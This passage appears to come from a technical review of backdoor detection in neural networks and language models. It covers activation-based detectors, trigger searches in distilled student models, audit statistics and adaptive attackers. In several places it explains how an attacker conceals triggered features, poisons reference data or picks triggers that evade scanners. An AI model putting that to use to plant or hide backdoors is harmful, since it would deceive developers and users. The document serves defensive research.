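3. It uses the other 20% of the clean examples to put the layers on a common scale, by subtracting each layer's average distance and dividing by the standard deviation.
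4. It takes the highest of these scaled distances as the input's score.

DAN needs only one pass through the model per input. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 0.5% of triggered inputs on average on SST-2 (short film reviews), 3.1% on IMDB (long ones) and 9.5% on tweets. The best earlier method, RAP, missed 9% to 19%. DAN did much worse than its average in some tests, missing 30% of triggered tweets under embedding poisoning, and 45% of triggered reviews when a fixed sentence was the trigger in DeBERTa, a newer language model.

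The researchers say that relying on a single layer fails badly against some attacks, but they show this only for layers 6 and 12. Layer 8 separated at least 99% of pairs correctly under all six attacks. Combining layers is still safer for a developer who can't run this comparison, and layer 8 might not work as well in another model.

### DAN's test against a prepared attacker

An attacker who expects DAN can train the model with a penalty that keeps the features of triggered inputs close to those of clean inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues added such a penalty, with a large weight, to three attacks on SST-2. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that DAN missed.

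| Attack | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, rare word | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| BadNet, fixed sentence | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Embedding poisoning | 0.0 | 0.0 |

False alarms stayed between 4.8% and 5.7%. RAP missed 73% to 99% of triggered inputs on the same models. The penalty brought the features closer together overall, but some layers remained far from normal, and DAN's score depends only on the most unusual layer. The result is encouraging for BERT on one dataset, but the attacker used an existing penalty on feature distance and did not train against DAN's own score. Attackers have other ways to make features harder to separate.

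### Choosing layers by their behaviour on clean images

The choice of layer also matters for image classifiers. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, found that clean images approach their class's typical features earlier in the network than triggered images do. The difference is largest just before the trigger takes effect and can almost disappear by the final layers.

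Their method measures the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of the class the model predicts. The similarity is 1 if both point in the same direction. The developer finds the layer in the second half of the network where the similarity of clean images rises most, then adds up the similarities for that layer and the two before it.

Here is an example with invented averages for clean images of one class:

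| Layer | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The largest rise is at layer 12, so the method uses layers 10 to 12, where the similarities sum to 2.02 on average. It flags an image whose sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below this average. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the limit is 1.77, and the method flags an image with similarities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60, which sum to 1.45.

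Jebreel and colleagues compared their method with activation clustering and other detectors on six attacks. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | GTSRB, detected | GTSRB, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9 | 31.8 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| Layer-wise feature analysis | 98.1 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 5.9 |

Activation clustering did far worse here than in its original tests. It detected less than 5% of triggered traffic signs under four of the six attacks, probably because it uses final-layer activations, which overlap for triggered and clean signs.

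The new method's false alarm rates are also higher than its threshold implies. If the sums followed a bell curve, only 0.6% of clean images would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The rate for GTSRB is almost ten times that. One likely reason is that the reference set averages only about 30 images per traffic sign, compared with 100 per class for CIFAR-10.

In an extended abstract from 2024, Jebreel and colleagues describe an attacker who trains the model to reduce the angle between triggered and clean features. The detection rate fell slightly and the attack success rate barely changed, but the model lost so much clean accuracy that they think a user would reject it.

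### Whether these statistics are too coarse

Hu, Ding and colleagues (*DUP*, AAAI 2026) criticise DAN and similar detectors for relying on coarse statistics. They argue that distances alone miss subtle changes and that some layers contribute mostly noise. Their detector, MS, differs from DAN in two main ways.

It uses only the three layers in which clean examples of different classes are easiest to tell apart. It also measures how an input's features change between layers. The detector subtracts each layer's features from the next layer's and calculates how much of the total change follows one dominant direction, using the singular values $s_j$ of the resulting matrix:

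$$S = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The ratio $S$ is 1 if all the changes point the same way, and 1/3 if there are three equally large changes at right angles to one another. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to raise $S$. The final score is a weighted sum of $S$ and the Mahalanobis distance.

Across four attacks, four language models and three datasets, MS missed 6.3% of triggered inputs on average, with 5.9% false alarms, while DAN missed 48.4%. MS was less effective against some attacks, missing 44% of triggered inputs in BERT when the trigger was a sentence structure.

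DAN's results here are hard to reconcile with those in its original paper. The table shows the percentage of triggered SST-2 reviews that each detector missed in BERT.

| Type of trigger | DAN, original paper | DAN, tested by Hu and colleagues | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.0 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.3 | 95.6 | 0.0 |

The triggers and training settings differ, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. On one dataset of news topics, the retested DAN also flagged 41% of clean inputs, although its threshold was set for 5%. This suggests a problem with how the detector was fitted, perhaps too few clean examples to estimate the covariance matrix reliably. MS uses an estimate that is more stable with small samples.

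The paper's other experiments support only part of the criticism. Choosing layers helped greatly in some cases. For a rare-word trigger in BART, another language model, using the best three layers instead of all of them raised the probability of ranking a triggered input above a clean one from 75% to 99%. The measure of change between layers made a large difference in only one of 12 cases and changed the result by less than 1.5 points in the others. For the fixed-sentence trigger in BERT, MS scored 99.8% even with all layers, while DAN scored 58%, so much of MS's advantage there must come from something other than layer selection.

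Hu and colleagues also tested attacks that pull triggered features towards clean ones. They report only how well their cleaning method worked against these attacks, so we don't know how many triggered inputs MS would detect under them.

### Giving each example its own reference

A class can contain very different clean examples, so its average may be a poor reference for many of them. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate reference for each training image by mixing the features of trusted images from the same class. It chooses the mixture closest to the image's own features and examines the difference between the two.

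Suppose two trusted images have the features (4, 0) and (0, 4), which average (2, 2). A clean image at (1, 3) is an exact mixture of the two, so it leaves no remainder, even though it lies 1.4 from the average. A poisoned image at (2, 3) lies only 1 from the average, but the closest mixture is (1.5, 2.5), which leaves a remainder of (0.5, 0.5).

An unusual clean image can also have a large remainder if the trusted images don't cover it. SCR therefore looks for a remainder that many images in a class share, as one would expect if they contained the same trigger. It flags classes in which this shared remainder is unusually strong, then scores each image by how far its own remainder extends in the shared direction. SCR uses the trusted images to set the threshold.

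With 30 trusted images per class, SCR detected more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a false alarm rate below 2%. Models retrained without the flagged images had an average ASR below 1%. These are the strongest results for cleaning training data among the methods described here. However, the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet results omit three of the 12 attacks because the researchers could not get them to work well enough on those datasets. SCR also assumes a single target class, which it finds by comparing classes with one another.

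### Language models that write free text

A model that writes free text has no target class, so methods that compare an input with one class do not apply directly. Researchers have learned more about triggers in such models by studying Gaperon, a family of language models that acquired a harmless backdoor during pre-training. A Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to another language.

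*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined versions of a model with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The trigger's representation forms in the first quarter of the layers, and some of the components that process it also process ordinary French and German. A detector that looks for features unlike anything in clean text could therefore miss the trigger.

Knowing the target behaviour may not help with detection either. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes that classify text by language from the model's features labelled the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French.

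The signal is still detectable if one knows what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) decomposed the features of a model with a language-switching trigger into many simpler components. Some of these separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers selected them using triggered prompts, which a developer would not have. Switching off the components that detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing language, so a good detector does not necessarily show how to remove a backdoor.

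*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search for a trigger without knowing it in advance. The method fine-tunes a model to match another's activations, then looks for groups of prompts on which the two still differ. In one example, the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and the test covered 518 groups of ten prompts. In every model tested, the real trigger stood out more than similar prompts, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter. The developer still has to include the right prompts, which is much easier when the trigger is a natural topic than when it is a meaningless string.

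### Thresholds and base rates

A detector with good results in a paper can be almost useless in daily operation, because papers usually test on many triggered inputs and a real attacker may send very few. Suppose a detector flags 95% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones, and one input in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs. The share of alarms that are true is

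$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.2\%$$

The next table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate, with everything else the same.

| False alarm rate | Alarms per million inputs | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,090 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% |

Lowering the false alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which lets more triggered inputs through. Setting that threshold accurately also takes more clean data. With 200 held-back examples, a threshold for 5% false alarms depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. For a rate of 0.01%, the developer would need at least 10,000 examples to expect one above the threshold.

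Base rates are less of a problem when cleaning a distillation set, where poisoned examples have to be fairly common for the attack to work. If 1% of examples are poisoned, about 16% of the alarms from the same detector, with its 5% false alarm rate, are true. A false alarm also does less harm here, since it removes one training example rather than blocking a user's legitimate request.

When a model is in use, a developer could run a second check after each alarm. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the share of alarms that are true would rise from 0.2% after one check to 3.5% after both. Two detectors that use the same features would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should examine something else, such as whether rewording the input changes the answer.

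### What could differ in a distilled student

The detection figures for activation clustering, spectral signatures, DAN, layer-wise feature analysis, MS and SCR all come from models backdoored through poisoned data or direct changes to their weights. Because none of the figures is for a student that inherited its backdoor from a teacher, how well these detectors would work on students can only be inferred. MS is part of a defence that uses distillation, but only to clean the backdoored model after detection.

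A student usually has narrower layers than its teacher, which could make detection easier or harder. A layer with 768 features has a covariance matrix with about 295,000 distinct values, while one with 256 features has about 33,000, so the developer can estimate the smaller matrix from fewer clean examples. But narrower layers may force the student to represent the trigger with features that ordinary inputs use, which would make triggered inputs look less unusual.

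The type of distillation probably matters too. A student that copies the teacher's features may also copy the anomaly, for example when *CheatKD* forces chosen neurons to a fixed value. A student that learns only from outputs can represent the same behaviour differently, so a layer that works well for detecting triggers in the teacher may not work in the student.

The student's response to the trigger may be weaker or broader than the teacher's. De Muri and colleagues' composite triggers lost much of their attack success rate in distillation, and a weaker response may leave a smaller trace in the features. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, one student model also refused many prompts that contained a short string other than the trigger. A detector might flag these prompts too, which would raise false alarms if users often type stray characters. The student can also learn the backdoor late,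 so a developer who tests a detector during training may see only a faint signal.

The clean reference examples could be a more serious weakness. A developer without trusted data might ask the suspect teacher to generate or label them. If some contain the trigger, the detector learns to treat it as normal. Suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in clean inputs, and triggered inputs lie 6 above the clean mean. If 5% of the reference examples are triggered, the mean rises to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.65, so a typical triggered input scores 3.5 instead of 6. If 5% of the held-back examples are also triggered, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the held-back examples, about four in five triggered inputs go undetected.

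Removing rare strings from the reference set would not solve this for naturally occurring triggers, because even trusted reference examples would contain the high-contrast photographs that set off *INK* and the common words that make up composite triggers.

The choice of model also matters when cleaning a distillation set. If the teacher is clean and only the data are poisoned, the teacher has not learned to respond to the trigger, so its features may show nothing unusual. A student trained on the poisoned set has learned that response, so it is better to run activation clustering or SCR on the student's features. The developer would then have to remove the flagged examples and distil again.

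## Testing the student's behaviour for an inherited backdoor

A developer can test the finished student's behaviour directly, which can reveal even a backdoor that was dormant in the teacher, like SCAR's. If the developer suspects a particular trigger, perhaps because a scanner reconstructed one or an odd string recurs in the corpus, the test is a simple experiment. Otherwise the developer has to search for a trigger, and researchers have developed most search methods on models that were backdoored directly, not through distillation.

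### An experiment to copy

Sumit and colleagues offer the best template for testing a known trigger. They used three model families and placed the two-letter trigger either at a random point in the prompt or at the end. For each combination of family and placement they trained three teachers, making 18 in total. They then used each teacher to train a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

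Every model received the same 120 new instructions, each in eight versions. One version contained the trigger, one had no added string, and the other six each contained a control string, which resembles the trigger and sits in the same position but should have no effect. Each model answered every version eight times, for a total of 7,680 responses per model. A response counted as a hit only if it began with the exact wording of the planted refusal.

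The main measure is selectivity, the attack success rate (ASR) minus the average rate of the target behaviour on the control strings:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the ASR and $C_j$ is the rate on control string $j$. A model that responds to the trigger alone has a selectivity of 1. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused on 0.963 of triggered inputs and 0.514 of inputs with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.963 − 0.514 = 0.449. Their students' selectivity was 0.161 − 0.186 = −0.025.

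The table shows the averages for all three families with randomly placed triggers. Selectivity comes from unrounded rates, so its last digit can differ slightly.

| Model | With the trigger | With a control string | With no string | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 0.963 | 0.514 | 0.022 | 0.450 |
| Qwen student | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| Llama teacher | 0.995 | 0.383 | 0.008 | 0.612 |
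| Llama student | 0.474 | 0.284 | 0.081 | 0.190 |
| Gemma teacher | 0.999 | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.858 |
| Gemma student | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.058 | 0.537 |

Selectivity fell in every family, but for different reasons. The backdoor failed to transfer in Qwen, while in Gemma it transferred but became broader. The Gemma student still refused on most triggered inputs, but it also refused on the wrong strings nearly twice as often as its teacher.

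A selectivity near zero therefore does not show that a model is safe. The Qwen teachers that refuse almost any prompt ending in two stray letters have a selectivity of only 0.005. The Qwen student in the table refused 12% of ordinary instructions, compared with 1.5% for students whose distillation prompts contained no triggers. With 300 triggered prompts instead of 150, students refused about 35% of inputs with either the trigger or a control string and 20% of inputs with no string, but selectivity stayed at zero. The tester should look at the three rates first and use selectivity to summarise them.

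### Choosing the control strings

Measured selectivity also depends on which controls the tester compares with the trigger. In an additional experiment, Sumit and colleagues used a whole sentence about the regulatory climate as the trigger for Qwen. The teachers' selectivity was 0.17 when the controls were sentences about other outside circumstances, such as the weather, and 0.93 when they were sentences that asked for a particular kind of answer.

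The two-letter controls were unrelated to the trigger. It would be worth adding near misses, such as the trigger in capitals, which the study did not include. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. A Phi-4 model was much less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could also elicit harmful answers from backdoored models.

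### Students trained without the teacher

A student's backdoor may come from the poisoned examples alone rather than from the teacher. Comparing the student with those that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher helps separate the two causes. In two cases, they also trained students on the teacher's text without its logits. The table gives each student's selectivity.

| Family and position of the trigger | Full distillation | Teacher's text only | No teacher |
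|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.026 | – | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | – | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |

With the trigger at the end, Llama and Gemma students became almost as selective without a teacher as with one. The Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all three of their students reached about 0.91, so the students must have learned from the data which strings to respond to. Only Qwen's student needed the teacher, whose text alone accounted for about three quarters of the difference. Randomly placed triggers transferred only with the teacher, if at all. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can learn a trigger in a fixed position from 150 examples because the signal is consistent, but that a moving trigger is harder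 to learn without a teacher.

A developer can use this comparison to decide what to fix. If the student trained without a teacher has the same backdoor, replacing the teacher won't help, and the developer has to clean the corpus.

The comparison is harder to run in practice than in the study, because a student trained without the teacher needs another source of answers. If the corpus came with answers, the developer can train on those. If it contains only prompts, the developer could have a trusted model answer them, but that model would probably answer the triggered prompts normally. By testing the resulting student, the developer could learn whether the backdoor needs the suspect teacher's answers, but not whether an attacker who supplied both prompts and answers could have planted it.

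### Where in the prompt to put the trigger

A test can also miss a backdoor because it puts the trigger in the wrong place. The next table shows the ASR, in per cent, of models trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt and tested with it either inside the prompt or at the end. Ranges cover the three training runs.

| Model | Trigger inside the prompt | Trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma teachers | 44–89 | 94–100 |
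| Gemma students | 10–14 | 85–88 |
| Gemma students without a teacher | 11–12 | 77–79 |

The students respond to the trigger where it appeared in their own training data, even though their teachers respond more widely. Someone who had studied the Gemma teachers might reasonably assume that position hardly matters, test the student with the trigger inside the prompt, and wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. The Qwen and Llama teachers trained in this way barely responded to a trigger inside the prompt.

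A trigger doesn't always work best in the position used during training. Llama students trained with randomly placed triggers had an attack success rate of 46% with the trigger inside the prompt and 76% with it at the end. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, by contrast, found that position had very little effect in the backdoored models it examined, so a tester can't assume that position matters or that it doesn't. Sumit and colleagues did not test triggers at the start of the prompt.

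### An audit in steps

For a suspected trigger, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose at least 120 instructions that played no part in training, and use the same ones for the teacher and the student.
2. Make versions of each instruction with the suspected trigger, with no added string, with several unrelated control strings, and with fragments and near misses of the trigger.
3. Repeat this with the strings at the start, inside and at the end of the instruction.
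4. Define the target behaviour before looking at the responses. An exact match is easy to apply to a fixed refusal, but it misses paraphrases.
5. Compare the rates for the trigger, the controls and the plain instructions in both models, then calculate selectivity.
6. If the student responds to the trigger, train a reference student on the same corpus without the suspect teacher and test it in the same way.

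The developer should audit the exact student they will deploy. Three students of one Qwen teacher had selectivities of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.66, although they differed only in which prompts contained the trigger and in the order of training. A small change to the corpus can matter even more. Qwen students had an ASR of 7% for a trigger at the end when the corpus had 60 triggered prompts, and 95% when it had 150.

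### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the student never shows the target behaviour in 120 independent trials with the trigger. If the true ASR is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{120}$. Setting it to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

The developer can rule out an attack success rate above about 2.5% with reasonable confidence. With 300 trials the bound falls to 1%, and with 3,000 it falls to 0.1%.

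Sampling several answers to each instruction helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same instruction tend to resemble each other. Eight answers to each of 120 instructions make 960 responses, which would give a bound of 0.3% if they were independent. If the correlation between answers to the same instruction were 0.5, the 960 responses would be equivalent to only $960/(1 + 7 \times 0.5) \approx 213$ independent ones, and the bound would be 1.4%. When every result is negative, the correlation can't be estimated from the data, so it is safer to count instructions than responses. Sumit and colleagues correctly resample whole instructions when they calculate their intervals.

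The bound applies only to the trigger, position and kind of instruction tested, so it doesn't limit how the student responds to any other string.

### Guessing the trigger

For very short triggers, a developer can try every possibility. There are 676 pairs of lower-case letters, so testing each pair with five instructions would take 3,380 responses, fewer than half of what Sumit and colleagues collected for each model. This would miss a trigger with an ASR of 50% only about 3% of the time. Trying every possibility soon becomes impossible as the number of possible triggers grows, since a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 22.5 billion possible two-token triggers.

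A broad backdoor is easier to find because the developer doesn't need the right string. Qwen students trained with the trigger at the end refused on 44% of inputs with a wrong string, and Llama students on 6%. With 50 prompts that each end in a different pair of letters, a developer would expect about 22 refusals from the Qwen student and three from the Llama student, compared with about two and almost none without the added letters. These estimates are based on only six control strings, but the test takes so little effort that there is no good reason to skip it.

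For anything longer, the developer needs a method that narrows the search, and each such method relies on a trace the backdoor leaves in the model.

### Memorised examples and fixed answers

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples continuations with 510 different settings. In backdoored models, many of these continuations reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output and tries them as triggers. It ranks them by how much they change the model's answer, how predictable they make it, and how little attention they receive from the rest of the prompt.

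According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

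In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the attacker's target answer instead of the trigger. During training, a backdoored model learns that each token of the target answer follows the one before it. The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the answer's first token, appending it to each of about 20 clean prompts. If the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt, that text is probably a planted answer. On 153 models, the probability that a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods.

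Both scanners suit a developer who has the student's weights, but distillation may remove the traces they need. A student can memorise triggered prompts only if its corpus contained them, so one that acquired its backdoor from the teacher's logits on clean prompts has none to reproduce. Even a model that was poisoned directly may not memorise them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorisation when testing the Microsoft scanner on one of its own backdoored models. *BAIT* needs the answer to be much the same for every prompt, which excludes a backdoor that makes the student comply with harmful requests. It might also struggle with a fixed refusal, because clean models also complete the opening words of a refusal predictably.

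### Amplifying small changes on ordinary prompts

Some hidden behaviours slightly shift a model's token probabilities on every prompt without changing what it writes. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta et al., 2026) makes these shifts visible by distilling the suspect model again into a copy too limited to imitate it fully.

The copy is the suspect's base model with its weights frozen. The only part that learns is a cartridge, a short block of internal states that the model reads as if it were 16 extra tokens before the prompt. Training on 5,000 ordinary instructions minimises the divergence between the suspect $\pi_s$ and the base model with its cartridge $\pi_\alpha$:

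$$\min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_s(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)$$

The cartridge can store only changes that recur across many prompts. Suppose a planted preference raises the log-probability of "owl" by 1.0 on ordinary prompts, while many small, unrelated changes lower it by 0.8. The net shift of 0.2 is too small to notice. A cartridge that captures the preference but only half of the unrelated changes produces a shift of 0.6, three times as large. A copy with enough capacity would reproduce all the changes, so the preference would stay hidden.

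Talaei and colleagues planted a preference for owls or the soft drink Fanta, then had two automated auditors question each model. The researchers told the auditors to look for a preference but not which one. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which each auditor named the correct preference. The paper gives no Qwen3 results for the second auditor.

| Model and preference | Petri, suspect | Petri, with cartridge | AuditBench, suspect | AuditBench, with cartridge |
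|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| Llama, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 17 | 67 |
| Qwen3, owls | 12 | 40 | – | – |
| Qwen3, Fanta | 8 | 47 | – | – |

Full copies of the Llama suspects, and copies trained with LoRA, did much worse, with at most 47% of Petri sessions successful. This supports the idea that limited capacity exposes the preference. But LoRA copies did no better at the lowest ranks, where their capacity is also limited, so the form of the cartridge must matter too. The researchers had planted each preference by distilling a model that was following an instruction at the start of its prompt, and a cartridge takes the place of that kind of instruction.

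A success rate of 40% is less useful than it looks, because a developer who doesn't know what was planted can't tell which reports are correct. In about a quarter of sessions on the Llama models, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. The developer would have to look for recurring findings, and on Qwen3 a true finding might not recur much more often than a false one. Talaei and colleagues report no audits of models without a planted preference, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some of the percentages, such as 8% and 12%, are impossible with the 30 sessions per model that the paper describes, so small differences should carry little weight.

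The cartridge's size also matters. Among sizes from 4 to 64 tokens, 16 worked best for both preferences, but the researchers compared sizes by asking the models about the planted topic. They recommend that a defender try every size and keep the strongest signal. Trying every size requires more audits and creates more chances of a false finding.

A developer who distils already has the two things the method requires: the model the student started from and the finished student's token probabilities. But the method may not work well on an ordinary distilled student, because the largest change since the starting point should be what the student learned from its teacher, and a small cartridge might capture mainly that. In one reassuring experiment, an owl preference was still detectable in 28 of 30 sessions after 100 steps of further training on mathematics, but learning a new teacher's whole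 style of answering would be a bigger change.

The method is also unlikely to find a rare trigger. Its 5,000 instructions don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor that changes behaviour only when triggered leaves no difference to amplify. Clean distillation removes ordinary backdoors for the same reason. Talaei and colleagues also expect the amplification to weaken for backdoor triggers. Nobody appears to have tried the method on De Muri and colleagues' composite triggers, which would be the most promising target because they reach the student through small shifts on ordinary prompts.

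### Searching by topic

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes activation matching, which trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's features on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then flags prompts on which the two still differ. For a distilled student, a natural choice of clean model would be the one it started from before distillation. The trigger must be absent from the ordinary prompts, because otherwise the clean model learns the backdoor too and the difference disappears, so a composite trigger made of common words would probably escape detection.

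In the Harry Potter example, the group of ordinary questions about the books ranked first, so a tester could find the topic without including the exact trigger in the prompts. A trigger that is a meaningless string has no such related prompts. The paper warns that a clean result does not prove a model is free of hidden behaviour.

Two other methods try to recover the trigger from the model's internals. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. It succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads candidate tokens from the fine-tuned weights without running the suspect model. The method found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but for none of 16 built to evade it. Its success on ordinary backdoors might not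 carry over to a student that inherited its backdoor from a teacher.

A developer can test how well a search works on their own pipeline by planting a harmless backdoor. They train a second student in the same way, but add a known trigger to some of the prompts and pair those prompts with a fixed, innocuous answer. They then give this student to a colleague who doesn't know the trigger. If the colleague's search misses the backdoor, a negative result on the real student means very little. If the search finds it, the developer has some reason to trust a negative result, though only for backdoors that enter by the same route and leave similar traces.

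## Testing defences against attackers who know them

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far against attacks that already existed. But a determined attacker can read the paper, download the code and plan around the defence. In an adaptive attack, the designer likewise knows the defence and tries to defeat it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they almost never include such a test. Over 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark.

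Abad and colleagues also reran a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and the defences did much worse than originally reported. The five attacks they list are general-purpose, so an attack tailored to one defence could do more damage.

### How to run the test

An adaptive test of a distillation defence has four steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and controls, including whether they know the student's architecture and the distillation data.
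2. Aim the attack at the quantity that the defence measures, and check that the attack changes it.
3. Repeat the attack at several strengths.
4. Report attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and detection rate together, with the defence switched on and off.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) illustrates the first step. Its attacker knows the defence and can read the whole training set, but can influence training only by adding poisoned examples. The defence examines the suspect model and CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. An attacker could target either, so the paper tests an attack on each.

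*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) illustrates the second step. Its defence relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and gives the network an extra branch meant to absorb the backdoor early in training. In one of the paper's adaptive tests, the attacker tries to slow down the learning of poisoned examples. In this test on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced ASR from 99.99% to 0% and raised clean accuracy from 88.23% to 94.49%. This is a strong result if the attack did slow the learning. If it didn't, the test was no harder than an ordinary one, so a tester should measure the quantity the attack targets, here the learning speed, as well as the outcome.

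A backdoor's strength matters because concealment usually reduces it. Suppose a detector blocks suspicious inputs, and the attacker can train the model to make triggered inputs look more ordinary. The percentages below are invented. The last column is the attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses.

| Effort spent on concealment | ASR without the detector | Clean accuracy | Triggered inputs detected | ASR with the detector |
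|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 92 | 95 | 4.9 |
| Low | 90 | 92 | 70 | 27.0 |
| Medium | 70 | 90 | 35 | 45.5 |
| High | 20 | 86 | 10 | 18.0 |

The attacker would choose medium concealment. A tester who tried only the strongest concealment would underestimate the risk by more than half, and one who reported only the detection rate would pick the wrong row as the most dangerous.

The run without the defence is easy to forget, and RobustKD's adaptive test lacked it.

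### When triggered and clean features do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCR all assume that poisoned examples have measurably different features from clean ones. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, call this the feature separability assumption. They tested six defences against TaCT, Adap-blend and Adap-patch, three published attacks designed to merge the features of poisoned and clean examples. Each attack mislabelled only 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training images.

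The table shows the ASR and clean accuracy of the models after each defence, in per cent.

| Defence | TaCT | Adap-blend | Adap-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 / 93.7 | 84.4 / 93.7 | 66.1 / 92.7 |
| Beatrix | 86.5 / 93.7 | 80.3 / 93.7 | 65.2 / 92.9 |
| CCAUD | 86.0 / 93.7 | 80.3 / 93.7 | 65.0 / 93.0 |
| PIPD | 14.8 / 37.3 | 1.7 / 0.9 | 20.9 / 24.6 |
| FCT | 1.7 / 8.9 | 1.6 / 22.5 | 43.4 / 74.9 |
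| ConfusLearn | 0.9 / 92.3 | 31.3 / 47.1 | 33.9 / 78.6 |
| LFPD | 0.1 / 93.2 | 4.8 / 92.7 | 6.3 / 91.3 |

Beatrix and CCAUD, which look for unusual features, flagged almost nothing, so the backdoors survived. PIPD and FCT flagged so many clean images that removing the influence of those images ruined the model. PIPD's model classified fewer than one image in 100 correctly, so its low attack success rate of 1.7% is not evidence that the defence worked.

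Local-Feature-Powered Defense (LFPD), the researchers' own method, changes the training so that poisoned images do separate. It finds ten distinctive corners in every image and compares the patches around them with those in other images. The share of corners that match is the similarity $s_{ij}$ of images $i$ and $j$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, \big\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\big\|$$

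where $\phi$ gives an image's features. The second term pulls the features of similar images together. LFPD sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless it exceeds the highest similarity found between trusted images of the two classes, so it acts only on pairs that share something unusual, such as a trigger. The poisoned images then form a cluster of their own. LFPD flags them as outliers from the trusted images' features and trains the model to unlearn their labels.

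LFPD detected every poisoned image in all three attacks, with false alarms on at most 0.3% of clean ones. A developer should expect worse results, because for all six defences Guo, Demontis and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated poisoned from clean images, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. They also measured ASR with the same trigger as in training, although they note that a more visible one would work better for two of the attacks. They did not test an attacker who knows about LFPD and targets its corner matching.

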